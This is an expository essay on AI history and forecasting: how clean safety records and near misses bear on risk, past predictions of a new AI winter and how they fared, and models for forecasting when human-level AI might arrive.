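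Near misses don't always have this effect. In a later hurricane study, *Near-miss events, risk messages, and decision making* (Dillon and Tinsley, 2015), people told about an earlier storm that had done no harm were less likely to protect themselves than people told about a near miss with obvious damage or about no earlier storm at all. *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making* (Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin, 2012) similarly distinguishes a disaster that didn't happen from one that almost did. All of these studies used exercises with little at stake, though the NASA staff who took part in 2008 had relevant experience.

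Evidence from real organisations is consistent with this. *What your company can learn from NASA's tragedies* (BYU News, 2014) reports that Peter Madsen studied problems on two decades of unmanned NASA missions and found that staff were less likely to report near misses when the agency put less emphasis on safety. Less reporting would have made the record look cleaner at those times.

### Taleb's turkey

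Nassim Taleb, a former options trader, retold Russell's chicken example with a turkey in *The Black Swan* (2007). A butcher feeds the turkey for a thousand days, and each meal makes it more confident that people wish it well. It is most confident just before Thanksgiving, when it is in the most danger.

After 1,000 safe days, Laplace's rule gives Taleb's turkey a 1 in 1,002 chance of dying the next day. That estimate would be sensible if the risk were the same every day, but the risk depends on the calendar, and on that next day death is close to certain. Taleb pointed out that the butcher isn't surprised. The turkey doesn't know the butcher's plans, and it couldn't learn them from another thousand days of being fed.

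Taleb's turkey story shows that a long clean record can be worthless, but it doesn't show how often that is true of other systems. Taleb chose an animal that people raise to be killed, so its fate was certain. Someone with a similar run of good days may be in the position of the turkey or of a well-treated family dog, and can't tell which from the record because both animals have had the same number of meals.

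The warning "You have only been lucky so far" also cannot show when a crisis will come, since it applies equally well to a bank in its second year and in its two-hundredth. A critic who repeats it every year will be right if a crisis ever comes, but will not have helped anyone decide when to sell or how much to spend on protection. For that, people need something to measure, such as Minsky's ratio of income to debt payments, the slenderness of a bridge or the number of damaged seals.

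### When a clean record is strong evidence

A record without a crisis should lower anyone's estimate of the risk at least slightly, provided that people would have noticed and reported a crisis, because such a record is more likely when the risk is low. A system may also get safer as it changes. The Space Shuttle's main engines had about 16 serious failures in 250,000 seconds of running, 13 in the first half and three in the second, as engineers found and fixed faults. An average over the whole period would have overstated the later engines' failure rate.

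A record without a crisis is strong evidence when it covers a very large number of trials under fairly stable conditions. Between February 2009 and January 2025, no accident on a US passenger airliner killed more than one person, over more than 100 million flights. The rule of three puts the upper limit on the risk of a deadlier crash at about 3 in 100 million flights. Aircraft, routes and crews changed only gradually during those years, and airlines and regulators kept investigating incidents. The arguments from Russell to Taleb give passengers little reason to think that flying is more dangerous than this record suggests.

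Still, a good average safety record can hide a particular danger. Madsen, Dillon and Tinsley studied data from 1990 to 2007 and found that airlines learned from near misses mainly when the incidents were of a kind already known to cause accidents. Georgetown University's *U.S. Airlines Learning from Accident Close Calls, But They Can Try Harder* describes a Southwest Airlines jet that ran off a short runway in Burbank, California, in March 2000 and stopped near a petrol station. The pilots had made a steep, fast approach of a kind that had worked before.

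Georgetown University also cites a month of data from four airports with equipment that tracks aircraft on the ground. None of them had a taxiway collision between two aircraft, but aircraft came within three seconds of colliding about 5 times per 100,000 encounters at New York's Kennedy airport, 8 in Atlanta, 9 in Minneapolis and 30 in Memphis. The Memphis rate is uncertain because it comes from only five events. Counting only collisions would have shown no difference between the four airports.

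On 29 January 2025 an army helicopter and an airliner collided near Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing all 67 people on the two aircraft. In the airport's records, investigators found 85 occasions between October 2021 and December 2024 when a helicopter and an airliner had come within 1,500 feet of each other horizontally and less than 200 feet vertically. One crash in more than 100 million flights barely changes the average risk of flying, but the 85 near misses were evidence about the risk on one helicopter route beside one runway, and that evidence was available before the crash.

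## Recovery, and predictions of a new winter that failed, 1993 to 2025

The collapse of expert systems damaged AI's reputation, and when AI boomed again in the 2010s, many people expected another crash. No new winter had come by the end of 2025. Some of those who predicted one correctly foresaw trouble for a particular technology, usually self-driving cars, but that trouble did not spread to the rest of AI.

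### Speech, translation and other names for AI

The IBM speech group that made such progress during the winter had given up handwritten rules of English in the 1970s. Its director, Fred Jelinek, preferred to count words. Suppose someone says "turn", followed by a sound that could be "right" or "write". In a rule-based system, a linguist has to write a rule for choosing "right", and do the same for thousands of similar cases. A statistical system only needs a large amount of text. If "turn right" occurs 900 times in it and "turn write" never does, the program chooses "right". IBM's programs combined such counts with a measure of how well each word matched the sound, using a technique called a hidden Markov model.

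Machine-readable text was scarce before the web. Haigh recounts in Communications of the ACM that IBM found 100 million words of it in legal documents it had transcribed while defending itself in antitrust cases. In the late 1980s the company also applied statistical methods to translation, using the records of the Canadian Parliament, which exist in both English and French. By about 1992 these methods had entered the mainstream of language research and were displacing handwritten rules. So machine translation, the first branch of AI to lose most of its public funding, was making technical progress in the worst years of the winter.

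The name "AI" was still a liability. Mitchell (2021), in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, recalls that when she finished her doctorate in 1990, people advised her not to use the term "artificial intelligence" in her job applications. Companies went on automating decisions with if-then rules, but called the rules "business logic". Statisticians and engineers who worked on getting computers to learn from data mostly called their subject machine learning or pattern recognition.

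### Training the middle layers

Neural networks also came back under other names. In 1986 David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams publicised a practical way to train a network's middle layers, which researchers in the 1960s had lacked. The method, backpropagation, starts from the error in the output and works backwards to find how much each weight contributed to it. For example, if a very small network multiplies an input of 1 by a first weight of 2, and the result by a second weight of 3, the output is 6. If the right answer is 5, the squared error is 1.

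1. A tiny increase in the second weight would raise the squared error by 4 times as much (twice the error of 1, times the 2 that reaches that weight).
2. A tiny increase in the first weight would raise it by 6 times as much (twice the error of 1, times the second weight of 3).
3. The procedure subtracts a hundredth of each figure from the matching weight, which leaves a first weight of 1.94 and a second of 2.96.
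4. The output is now 5.74, and the squared error has fallen to 0.55.

Repeating this over many examples trains the whole network, but it takes a lot of data and compute. Bell Labs had an early success in reading handwritten digits, using examples from the US Postal Service. A well-known version from 1998 had about 60,000 weights and learned from 60,000 small black-and-white images.

Most of the field remained unconvinced. In 2011 Michael Wooldridge, who chaired the main European AI conference, invited machine learning specialists to join its programme committee, but few accepted. But Hinton and two of his students had already spent the summer of 2009 applying neural networks to speech at Microsoft, and within months they had matched a system that the company had been developing for over a decade.

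### The ImageNet result of 2012

ImageNet is a collection of more than 14 million photographs labelled by people. From 2010, researchers competed every year to write programs that sorted photographs into 1,000 of its categories. Each program could make five guesses per photograph, and the error rate was the share of photographs for which all five were wrong. The winners had error rates of 28.2% in 2010 and 25.8% in 2011.

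In 2012 Hinton and two of his students, Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever, entered a neural network later called AlexNet in the ImageNet competition. Its error rate was 15.3%. The best of the other teams, using older methods, had an error rate of 26.2%, about the same as the best result a year earlier.

AlexNet was the same general kind of network as the digit reader of 1998, but it had 60 million weights, a thousand times as many. *Ten Years after ImageNet* (Chawla, Nakov and colleagues, 2022) gives the two usual reasons for its success, graphics processors and the large collection of labelled pictures. Training took six days on two of these processors. The pictures had accumulated on the web and people had bought the chips mostly to play games, so neither came from an AI programme's plan to build intelligent machines.

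The result persuaded people partly because the ImageNet organisers scored every team on the same photographs, whose labels the teams had not seen. A company demonstrating an expert system could choose its own cases, as the Georgetown team had chosen its sentences in 1954. The method also kept improving, and by 2015 the winning error rate was 3.6%, compared with roughly 5% for a researcher who had practised on the test. By then, similar networks were also doing well at speech and translation.

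Large internet companies already had the data and computers that the method needed, and could use better speech and image recognition immediately. In 2013 Google bought a company made up of Hinton and his two students, reportedly for $44 million, and the next year it paid around £400 million for DeepMind, a London laboratory with few products. Haigh writes that investment eventually exceeded that of the expert-system boom.

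### Self-driving cars

Carmakers made some of the new boom's most specific promises. Popular Science's *Another AI winter could usher in a dark period for artificial intelligence* listed several in 2018. Elon Musk of Tesla had said a fully autonomous car would be on the road that year. General Motors (GM) was aiming for 2019, and Ford was aiming for 2021 with a car that had no steering wheel or pedals.

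On 18 March 2018 an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a dark road. Federal investigators found that the car had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact. Its software first classified her as a vehicle, then switched between "vehicle", "other" and "bicycle". Each time the label changed, the software discarded her earlier positions, so it could not detect that she was crossing. Uber had also disabled the emergency braking that came with the car, and the safety driver had been looking at her phone. Piekniewski (2018), in *AI winter is well on its way*, objected that the car did not need to identify what was in front of it before avoiding it, which seems right.

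Human drivers in the United States are involved in about 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles. Uber's test cars had driven roughly 3 million miles, so at the human rate there was only about a 4% chance of a death by then. By the rule of three, a company would need about 250 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its cars were at least as safe as human drivers. The promised dates were so unrealistic partly because a car can drive well for a whole day and still be far from that standard, with a long list of rare situations left to handle.

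Uber sold its self-driving unit in December 2020. Ford and Volkswagen closed their joint venture, Argo AI, in October 2022, and Ford wrote off $2.7 billion. GM's subsidiary Cruise began charging for driverless rides in San Francisco in June 2022. On 2 October 2023 a human driver there hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car, which hit her, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet as it tried to pull over. California suspended Cruise's permits that month and accused the company of withholding video of the dragging. GM stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis in December 2024.

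Waymo, which began as a Google project, kept going. It gave about 15 million rides in 2025, more than three times as many as the year before, and by early 2026 it was giving over 400,000 a week. Its own analysis of 127 million driverless miles found about 90% fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers would have had. (Injuries are much more common than deaths, so they need fewer miles to compare.)

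Investors left the self-driving industry and later returned. *我们研究了914家AI公司，重新理解了泡沫* (2026), a study of 914 AI companies published on the Chinese business news site Huxiu, found that self-driving companies raised $11.1 billion in 2021, $1.7 billion in 2023 and $18.7 billion in the first eleven months of 2026, all in 2025 dollars. The money later went to fewer companies. Cruise, the largest recipient from 2016 to 2021, received 23% of the total in that period, while Waymo received 68% from 2024 to 2026.

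If self-driving cars were a separate field, the deaths, missed deadlines, closures and 85% fall in funding would count as a winter. Chawla and colleagues warned on 6 October 2022 that the failure of a flagship like self-driving vehicles could cause a winter across AI. Argo closed less than three weeks later, but five weeks after that OpenAI released ChatGPT, and money poured into AI. Investors evidently didn't treat self-driving cars as a test of the rest of AI. They had some reason not to, since a chatbot can be useful even if one answer in twenty is wrong, while a car that made mistakes anywhere near that often could not go on the road.

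### Predictions of a winter, 2018 to 2020

A panellist in AIhub's *Can we avoid another AI winter* (2020) thought that the usual test of a winter was a fall in funding, but many predictions didn't specify a test.

Piekniewski, a researcher in machine vision, published his prediction of an AI winter in May 2018, and it drew nearly a quarter of a million views. His two main reasons were that self-driving cars were failing and that deep learning did not scale. Newer image networks used up to 100 times as much compute as AlexNet for what he considered little gain, and he doubted that training an AlexNet a thousand times bigger would give qualitatively better results. He also took the drop in Andrew Ng's tweets, from 0.8 a day in 2016 to 0.26, as a sign of fading confidence. He wrote that the winter, like a stock market crash, was almost certain to come but impossible to date.

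His follow-up that October, *AI winter* (2018), listed delays at Tesla, Waymo, Uber and Cruise, and that part has held up well. He also wrote that the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* was unsolved when he last checked. Within days, OpenAI announced a program that did well at it, and he added a correction. A program that had just lost to professionals at the game *Dota 2* beat the world champions the following April.

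Piekniewski's argument about scale held up less well. Image networks already made few errors on ImageNet, so a bigger one could not show much improvement there. In 2020 OpenAI released GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion weights, almost 3,000 times as many as AlexNet. It could write passable essays and do new tasks after seeing a few examples. Piekniewski was partly right that size alone wasn't enough, because GPT-3 used a newer design, the transformer. But he was wrong to generalize from one kind of network on one test to all of deep learning.

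Venture capital for AI also rose by over 70% to $9.3 billion in 2018, according to *AI Winter Sets In*, a 2019 item in the newsletter of Ng's teaching company. Piekniewski had already called hype a lagging indicator, so by his reasoning neither such figures nor sold-out conferences counted against his forecast. Hype may lag by a year or two, but without a date for the winter, no good news could prove the forecast wrong.

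*We analyzed 16,625 papers to figure out where AI is headed next* (Hao, January 2019) suggested, on the basis of 25 years of research, that the era of deep learning might be ending, because different methods had dominated AI in different decades. By the end of 2025, no other method had replaced it. Past turnover was a reasonable starting point for a forecast, but it came from a handful of methods, and none of the earlier ones had attracted nearly as much money and computing power as deep learning.

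*Probability of an Approaching AI Winter*, an essay by Sebastian Schuchmann that Salem Press dates to 17 August 2019, compared the AI boom of the time with those before earlier winters. Schuchmann was concerned that expectations had again exceeded what the methods could do. On that reasoning, disappointment should have led to funding cuts, as it had in the 1980s. Self-driving cars caused plenty of disappointment, but the cuts were mostly limited to that industry.

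Jerome Pesenti, Facebook's head of AI, made a more precise argument that December. He told *Wired* that the field would soon "hit the wall" because the cost of the biggest experiments was rising tenfold a year. It had reached seven figures, and he thought nobody could afford nine or ten. The sceptical website Mind Matters (2019) quoted him alongside Yoshua Bengio, who complained that a program with superhuman skill at one video game couldn't play any other. If the cost had kept rising tenfold a year, it would have reached at least $10 billion by 2023. It rose much more slowly, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that year that GPT-4 had cost more than $100 million. But that was already nine figures, so Pesenti was wrong about what companies could afford as well as how fast the cost would rise. He underestimated how much investors would pay, as did the critics of the Railway Mania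 who feared that the money would run out.

In January 2020, the BBC article *Researchers* reported a milder mood. Verena Rieser of Heriot-Watt University described a "general feeling of plateau", and Noel Sharkey of Sheffield preferred "AI autumn" to "winter". Edward Grefenstette of Facebook thought that more data and compute wouldn't suit every problem and that programs needed to learn from less data. A plateau should have meant few large advances in the next couple of years. GPT-3 came out within the year, and DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 predicted the shapes of many proteins about as accurately as laboratory experiments.

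### Walls and diminishing returns, 2022 to 2025

The psychologist Gary Marcus had thought since the 1990s that neural networks needed help from symbolic methods. He made the case again in March 2022 in *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall*, an article in *Nautilus*. Hinton had said in 2016 that deep learning would do better than radiologists within five years, and Marcus noted that it had not yet replaced a single one. He described a test in which GPT-3 had to continue a story about a thirsty person who had mixed a little grape juice into some cranberry juice. In GPT-3's continuation, the person drank it and died. He also cited a contest at the dungeon game *NetHack* in which a purely symbolic program had beaten the best neural network by a score of three to one.

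Marcus's main argument was about scaling laws, which describe how a language model gets better at predicting the next word as it grows. He objected that these laws were only observed regularities that might stop holding, and that predicting words was a different skill from understanding them. He cited results in which larger models were more fluent but no more truthful. If he was right, larger models should have kept failing at reasoning and common sense.

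They soon got much better at both. GPT-4 came out a year later, and recent models easily handle questions like the one about the juice. In July 2025 models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a gold medal. Marcus was right that hospitals would still need radiologists and that models would keep stating falsehoods with confidence. His preference for hybrids has also held up better than his title, since many newer systems write and run ordinary programs to check their work. But a neural network writes those programs, so this is not quite the design he had in mind.

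In November 2024, *The Information*, Bloomberg and Reuters reported that OpenAI and other companies were getting less from bigger models than they had hoped. The usual explanation was that companies were running short of good new text to train on. In an interview with Communications of the ACM, Marcus connected talk of "diminishing returns" with his 2022 essay.

Some diminishing of returns is part of the scaling laws themselves. In the version that Jared Kaplan and his colleagues at OpenAI published in 2020, the model's prediction error *L* depends on compute *C* like this:

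L ∝ C^−0.05

Ten times the compute multiplies the error by 10^−0.05, or 0.89. An error of 1 falls to 0.89 with the first tenfold increase and to 0.79 with the second. Each step takes ten times as much compute as the last and reduces the error by slightly less. The law had predicted this slowdown, so only errors above the curve would show that it had failed.

The reports implied that the next models would be only a little better. This was true of OpenAI's large model, which the company released as GPT-4.5 in February 2025. It got a lukewarm reception, and OpenAI withdrew it from its developer service within months. But OpenAI had already found another way to use compute. It trained models on problems with checkable answers, rewarding them for correct answers, and let them write out long chains of reasoning before answering. In December 2024 its o3 model scored 76% on ARC-AGI, a set of visual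 puzzles on which the earlier GPT-4o had scored 5%. Something similar had happened to processors after 2004, when clock speeds stalled but the number of calculations per chip kept rising.

OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025. Many users were disappointed, because Altman had talked it up for months and it felt like a smaller jump than the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4. Twelve days later, Fenollosa (2025) wrote in *The end of the winters* that some experts feared another winter if the bubble burst, although he disagreed with that framing. The fear rested on the idea that the technology was levelling off, which could be tested against the next few models.

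By one measure, GPT-5 was a large advance on GPT-4. The research organisation METR estimates the length of software task that a model can complete half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. The figure was about 5 minutes for GPT-4 and 2 hours 17 minutes for GPT-5. The jump looked small to users because OpenAI had released several models in between, and they compared GPT-5 with the most recent one. In November 2025 Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 reached nearly five hours, though the margin of error ran from under two hours to about twenty. By then people who asked whether a winter was coming were often thinking about finance. Cambridge Judge Business School's *Is there an AI Winter coming?* opened with Nvidia's share price, which had risen 16-fold in three years.

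*The prospect of an AI winter*, a 2023 post by Erich Grunewald, used an unusually clear definition of a winter: a fall of at least 50% in yearly global AI investment. It gave a 5% chance of one by 2030. By that definition, none of the predictions from 2018 to 2025 came true before the end of 2025.

### Mitchell's four fallacies

Forecasts of rapid success also had a poor record. Mitchell attributed this to four fallacies that lead people to underestimate how hard AI is.

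In the first, people treat success at a narrow task as a step towards general intelligence. Mitchell quotes the engineer Stuart Dreyfus, who compared this to saying that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards the moon. It was a fair criticism of IBM's chess computer Deep Blue, which could only play chess. Mitchell also used the example of GPT-3, which OpenAI's admirers had called a step towards general intelligence. That example has aged badly, because GPT-3's successors can write software, translate and solve mathematical problems with a single network. The fallacy is still worth watching for, but people can't identify it just by noting that a system started with a narrow task. They have to check whether the method works on other tasks.

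The second fallacy is to assume that what people find easy will be easy for machines. People see and walk without effort because those skills evolved over a very long time. Mitchell's warning has held up fairly well. By 2025 models could win Olympiad medals, but no company was selling a robot that could reliably tidy an ordinary house. However, she had also listed conversation among the hardest challenges for machines, and chatbots became good at it within two years.

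Mitchell took the third, "wishful mnemonics", from a 1976 article by Drew McDermott. A programmer who names part of a program UNDERSTAND may come to believe that it understands. Researchers name tests in the same way. After several programs beat people on a "reading comprehension" test, news reports announced that computers were better readers. But programs could often score well by picking up on superficial patterns in the questions. This is probably the most durable of the four, because its warning about labels applies however good the machines are.

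The fourth is the belief that intelligence is all in the brain and doesn't need a body. Most AI research assumes this, but Mitchell doubted it. Language models have since progressed much further without bodies than her doubts would suggest, though their record on physical tasks is weaker, so a modest version of her view could still be right.

Mitchell also expected the cycle of springs and winters to continue. She cited McDermott's 1984 "warning" about vehicles that fail to roll, but left out that he had called the scenario unlikely. Her account explains missed deadlines better than it explains winters. The self-driving promises for 2020 failed much as she describes, but funding for AI as a whole depended on what other programs could do.

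### A study of 914 companies

Dongcha Beating, a Chinese social media account, published its study on Huxiu on 3 December 2026. The study tried to measure both broken promises and movements of money, using 1,742 funding rounds and valuations and 239 public promises with a target year, the earliest from 1958.

They report that people kept about 10% of the promises on time. They list outcomes for 124 promises: 13 kept on time (10.5%), 5 kept late, 17 partly kept and 89 unkept. The other 115 presumably had target dates still in the future. The 13 kept on time are only about 5% of all 239 promises.

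Musk made 78 of the 239 promises and kept five on time. The study doesn't give the number of his promises that had come due, so the share that other people kept on time could be anywhere from 7% (8 of 119), if only the five he kept had come due, to 17% (8 of 46), if all 78 had. Self-driving accounts for 95 promises, so the sample is a better guide to that industry and to Musk than to AI researchers in general. People also remember and record bold promises more than cautious ones.

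The authors suggest that a promise for three years' time may take ten or more. They rely mainly on the 89 unkept promises, for which the median time elapsed was already 3.7 times the time promised. That figure depends partly on the age of the promises and will rise as long as they remain unkept. For the five promises that were kept late, the ratio was between 1.8 and 3.7. Simon and Newell's chess prediction took 39 years instead of ten, a ratio of 3.9, which is above that range, so the authors either classified it differently or made a mistake.

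On funding, they compared each branch of AI with itself a year earlier. In 14 of 84 comparisons, funding had fallen by more than half. Companies selling AI for office work raised $5.1 billion in 2021 and averaged under $0.7 billion in the next two years. Meanwhile developers of the most advanced general models went from $1.1 billion in 2022 to $18 billion in 2023 and $93.1 billion in 2025. The authors conclude that investors change tables but seldom leave the casino, and that money and people last left together in the late 1980s. (Attendance at the American AI association's conference fell from 5,334 in 1986 to 1,379 in 1993.)

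For the industry's total the study uses the Stanford AI Index, so the two sources can't confirm each other.

| Year | Global private investment in AI |
|---|---|
| 2021 | $145.4 billion |
| 2023 | $104.3 billion |
| 2025 | $344.7 billion |

The largest one-year fall in investment since 2013 was 22%, in 2022. The AI Index revises its figures for past years substantially as more deals come to light. Its 2023 edition put the 2022 fall at 26.7%, and its 2022 edition put the total for 2021 at only $93.5 billion. Both estimates of the fall are far below 50%.

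The idea that investors moved their money from one branch of AI to another doesn't fit 2022 very well. Total investment fell by about $32 billion that year, and the developers of advanced models raised only $1.1 billion, so most of the money that left other branches left AI altogether, at least for a while. Totals also can't show whether the same investors came back. A total across many branches normally varies less than the individual branches do, which explains some of the contrast.

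The Index also misses much of China's state funding. It puts private AI investment in China at about $12 billion in 2025, or 3.6% of the world total, while the Chinese data company IT Juzi counted 150.4 billion yuan, roughly $21 billion. Neither figure includes what large technology companies spend on AI from their own profits, so a cut in that spending could do serious damage before either figure fell.

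## How AI forecasts have allowed for stalls, 2012 to 2026

People who predicted a new AI winter mostly asked whether the field would lose funding. Other forecasters have asked when AI will do almost any mental work as well as people can, a milestone usually called human-level AI or artificial general intelligence (AGI). A technical stall or a loss of funding would delay that milestone, so every forecast of it depends on how likely a stall is, but few forecasters have given a numerical probability for one.

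### Dates from experts

Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI*, studied 95 published predictions, made since 1950, of when human-level AI would arrive. Armstrong reduced each prediction to a single year, usually the middle of a range or the year by which the predictor gave human-level AI a 50% chance. This made the predictions comparable but removed any allowance the predictors had made for delay.

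The predicted dates varied widely, often by fifty years. The most common prediction, made in 34 of the 95 cases, was that AI would arrive 16 to 25 years later. Only 12 of 55 predictions fell within five years of the predictor's expected death, which gives little support to the popular theory that people predict AI will arrive at the end of their own lives.

Armstrong and Sotala had expected the forecasts to be poor. Experts judge well mainly when they get quick feedback, and someone who predicts in 1965 that AI will arrive in 1985 gets none for twenty years. Managers can often estimate how long steady engineering will take, but nobody knew how to estimate when someone would prove the Riemann hypothesis, a mathematical conjecture then unproven. If human-level AI needs new ideas as well as effort, its arrival date is just as hard to estimate.

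Fifteen of the predictions had already failed by 2012, and they looked much like the rest. Armstrong and Sotala took this as a sign that newer predictions might share the older ones' faults. The comparison is weaker than it seems, because a prediction can fail only once its date has passed. A 1965 prediction that AI would take sixty years, for example, could not have been among the fifteen.

Armstrong and Sotala also reported, mistakenly, that experts and non-experts gave almost identical dates. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that the public data had no column for expertise. The two had apparently used a column that recorded whether a prediction relied on expert authority, so the futurist Ray Kurzweil appeared on both sides of the comparison. They accepted the correction. When Armstrong regrouped the data, the dates no longer looked almost identical, though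 the groups were small. Among predictions by researchers working specifically on AGI, 54% gave a date 10 to 25 years ahead, compared with 27% for other AI researchers and 13% for people outside AI and futurism.

Muehlhauser (2016), in *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?*, examined the common argument that people should discount today's forecasts because AI researchers have repeatedly been too optimistic. He found only one period, from 1956 to about 1973, when leading researchers often expected human-level AI within a few decades. The excitement of the early 1980s was mostly about expert systems that companies could sell. The collection of predictions he checked has only three from 1971 to 1992, all of which extrapolated computing power.

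Early opinion was more mixed than the famous quotations suggest. In a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists, 27% expected adult human-level AI within 20 years, 32% expected it in 20 to 50 years, and 42% expected it to take longer. By the late 1970s John McCarthy was saying that it would take between five and 500 years and require "1.7 Einsteins and 0.3 of the Manhattan Project". The supposedly repeated over-optimism about human-level AI was therefore a single episode, after which many researchers became more careful. Muehlhauser also warns against reading much into the published dates, since about 70% came from the first AI scientists, one close group of futurists and one series of interviews.

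Experts have done better with narrower targets. AI Impacts' *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 "Expert Survey on Progress in AI"* reports that AI had since advanced faster in writing text and code than researchers forecast, and more slowly in games and robotics. The scores were slight evidence that the researchers could tell which areas would move fastest. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Gruetzemacher, Dorner and colleagues, 2020) judges most past AI forecasts ineffective but singles out one success. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig plotted the ratings of the best chess programs from 1965 onwards, extended the line, and correctly predicted that a program would overtake Garry Kasparov in 1997. Their textbook came out in 1995, so the forecast covered only two years, but it was based on thirty years of data and had a target that everyone could recognise.

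### Davidson's model of years without success

There is no rating for human-level AI that forecasters can plot. In *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, Davidson (2021) asked what someone could reasonably believe about when AGI would arrive if they knew only when AI research began, how much effort had gone into it and that it had not yet succeeded. He defined AGI as programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, for no more money.

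In his model every year is a trial that might produce AGI, and each failure lowers the estimated chance for the next year:

chance of success next year = 1/(N + n/v)

Here 1/N is the chance of success a forecaster would have given the first year, n is the number of years without success, and v sets how slowly the estimate falls as those failures accumulate, with a larger v meaning a slower fall. Laplace's rule is the special case with N = 2 and v = 1. Applied to AI, it would have given a 50% chance of AGI in the first year of research and 91% within ten years, which is absurd for such an ambitious project.

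Davidson preferred a first-year chance of 1/300, with v = 1 and a start in 1956. By the end of 2020 there had been 64 failures, so the calculation goes like this:

1. The chance of AGI in 2021 is 1/(300 + 64), or 1/364. If 2021 also fails, the chance for 2022 is 1/365, and so on.
2. The chance of failing in all 16 years from 2021 to 2036 is 363/364 × 364/365 × … × 378/379. Nearly everything cancels, leaving 363/379.
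3. The chance of AGI by the end of 2036 is therefore 16/379, or about 4%.

Most of the pessimism comes from the choice of 1/300 as the first-year chance. Sixty-four years of failure reduced the yearly chance by less than a fifth, so Davidson concluded that the failure so far was not strong evidence against AGI by 2036. He chose the first-year chance by looking at other ambitious technologies and scientific goals, and thought that anything from 1/1000 to 1/100 was reasonable. In a comment on *Grokking Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, which explains the model, a reader objects that AI research never had a clear "first trial" with a sensible probability. Davidson would presumably answer that it doesn't need one, since a forecaster can estimate how likely success was in, say, the first 20 years and work back to a yearly figure.

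If each calendar year is one trial, a year in an AI winter counts as much as a boom year. Davidson also tried defining trials by growth in the number of researcher-years worked or in the compute used for the largest systems, both of which he expected to rise quickly. This raised his central estimate of the chance of AGI by 2036 from 4% to 8% for researchers and 15% for compute. Combining all the versions, with some weight on AGI being impossible, gave about 8%. Other choices he found plausible gave between 1% and 18%.

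Only the versions based on effort can represent a stall. If funding falls, fewer trials take place each year. If a winter halved the number of trials before 2036 in the calculation above, from 16 to 8, the chance of success would be 8/371, or about 2%. But a forecaster has to add the winter by hand, because the model includes no estimate of how likely one is.

The formula also ignores how close AGI seems to be. Davidson lists this as a weakness, and later events have made it a serious one. If AGI has not arrived by the end of 2026, the formula lowers its yearly chance from 1/364 to 1/370 to account for six more years without it. But ChatGPT and gold-medal results at the Mathematical Olympiad came during those years, and most people would treat them as a reason to raise the estimate.

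### Farmer and Lafond on steady trends

Extrapolating trends makes use of the evidence that Davidson left out, but trends can change. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, tested how reliable such extrapolation would have been in the past. They collected yearly costs for 66 technologies, from transistors to beer, and kept the 53 whose costs showed a statistically significant fall.

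They modelled the logarithm of a technology's cost as a random walk with a trend. Each year it changes by the average amount plus a random shock, and the next year starts from wherever the last one ended, so the shocks accumulate. A forecaster who estimates the trend from past data and extends it will make errors with a variance of

σ²(τ + τ²/m)

where σ is the typical size of a yearly shock, τ is the number of years ahead, and m is the number of past yearly changes used to estimate the trend. The first term, τ, comes from the accumulating shocks. The second comes from not knowing the true trend, an error that grows every year the forecaster extends the line. With m = 5, the bracket is 10 for a forecast five years ahead and 100 for twenty years ahead, so the typical error, which is the square root of the variance, roughly triples.

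Farmer and Lafond then made more than 6,000 forecasts as if from past dates, each using about six years of data and looking up to twenty years ahead. The errors grew with the length of the forecast much as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as predicted. The best explanation was that shocks come in runs, so a year of poor progress is more likely to be followed by another.

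Those runs make a big difference to the chance of a long stall. Solar panels had been getting cheaper by about 10% a year, with σ = 0.15 and 33 years of data. In 2013, how likely was it that they would cost at least as much in 2030 as they did then?

- The trend implies a fall of 1.7 in the logarithm of the price over 17 years, which would leave panels at about 18% of their 2013 price.
- By the simple formula, the variance is 0.15² × (17 + 17²/33), or 0.58, which makes the typical error 0.76. An error of 1.7 would be more than twice that, and has a chance of only about 1%.
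- Allowing for runs of bad years raises the typical error to 1.03 and the chance to about 5%, the figure Farmer and Lafond published.

Farmer and Lafond did not count how often trends broke. They write that the data contain several clear breaks, that the measured errors include the effects of these breaks, and that breaks are "not so large and so common" as to make forecasting useless. This is reassuring only about technologies that kept improving, because Farmer and Lafond had dropped 13 that did not improve enough over the whole period, including nuclear electricity, whose cost rose. A forecaster in 1970 could not have known which technologies would keep improving. Progress also tended to be a little slower than forecast at long range, although for forecasts up to 11 years ahead the difference could be due to chance.

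AI has a shorter record than solar panels. METR's measurements of the length of software tasks that models can complete start with models from 2019, which gives about seven yearly changes by 2026. In a forecast seven years ahead, uncertainty about the trend itself would contribute as much variance as all the shocks during those years. The formula was tested only on costs, and nobody has shown that it applies equally well to abilities.

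### Extrapolating compute and task length

Many AI forecasters have extrapolated compute. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) reviews these attempts. Around 2000, Ray Kurzweil and Shane Legg each predicted AGI for the late 2020s. In 2020, Ajeya Cotra estimated how much compute it would take to train something like a human brain, counted better algorithms as extra compute, and got a median date of 2050. Later models, including Davidson's, added the possibility that AI would speed up its own development by automating parts of the research.

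Since 2025 more of the attention has gone to METR's estimates of a model's "time horizon", the length of task that it completes half the time. Time horizons doubled roughly every seven months from 2019 to 2025. In January 2026 Cotra, who now works at METR, used that trend to forecast the longest time horizon at the end of the year. The best measured model then had a horizon of about five hours, and extending the trend gave a little under 20 hours. She guessed 24 hours, with a one in five chance that it would be above 40.

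Within weeks, METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.6 had a time horizon of about 12 hours. The estimate was very uncertain, with a 95% range from 5 to 66 hours, because METR had few tasks long enough to challenge the model. In March, Cotra wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that her forecasts for software already felt much too conservative. The history of AI winters would suggest the opposite error, a forecast that was too high.

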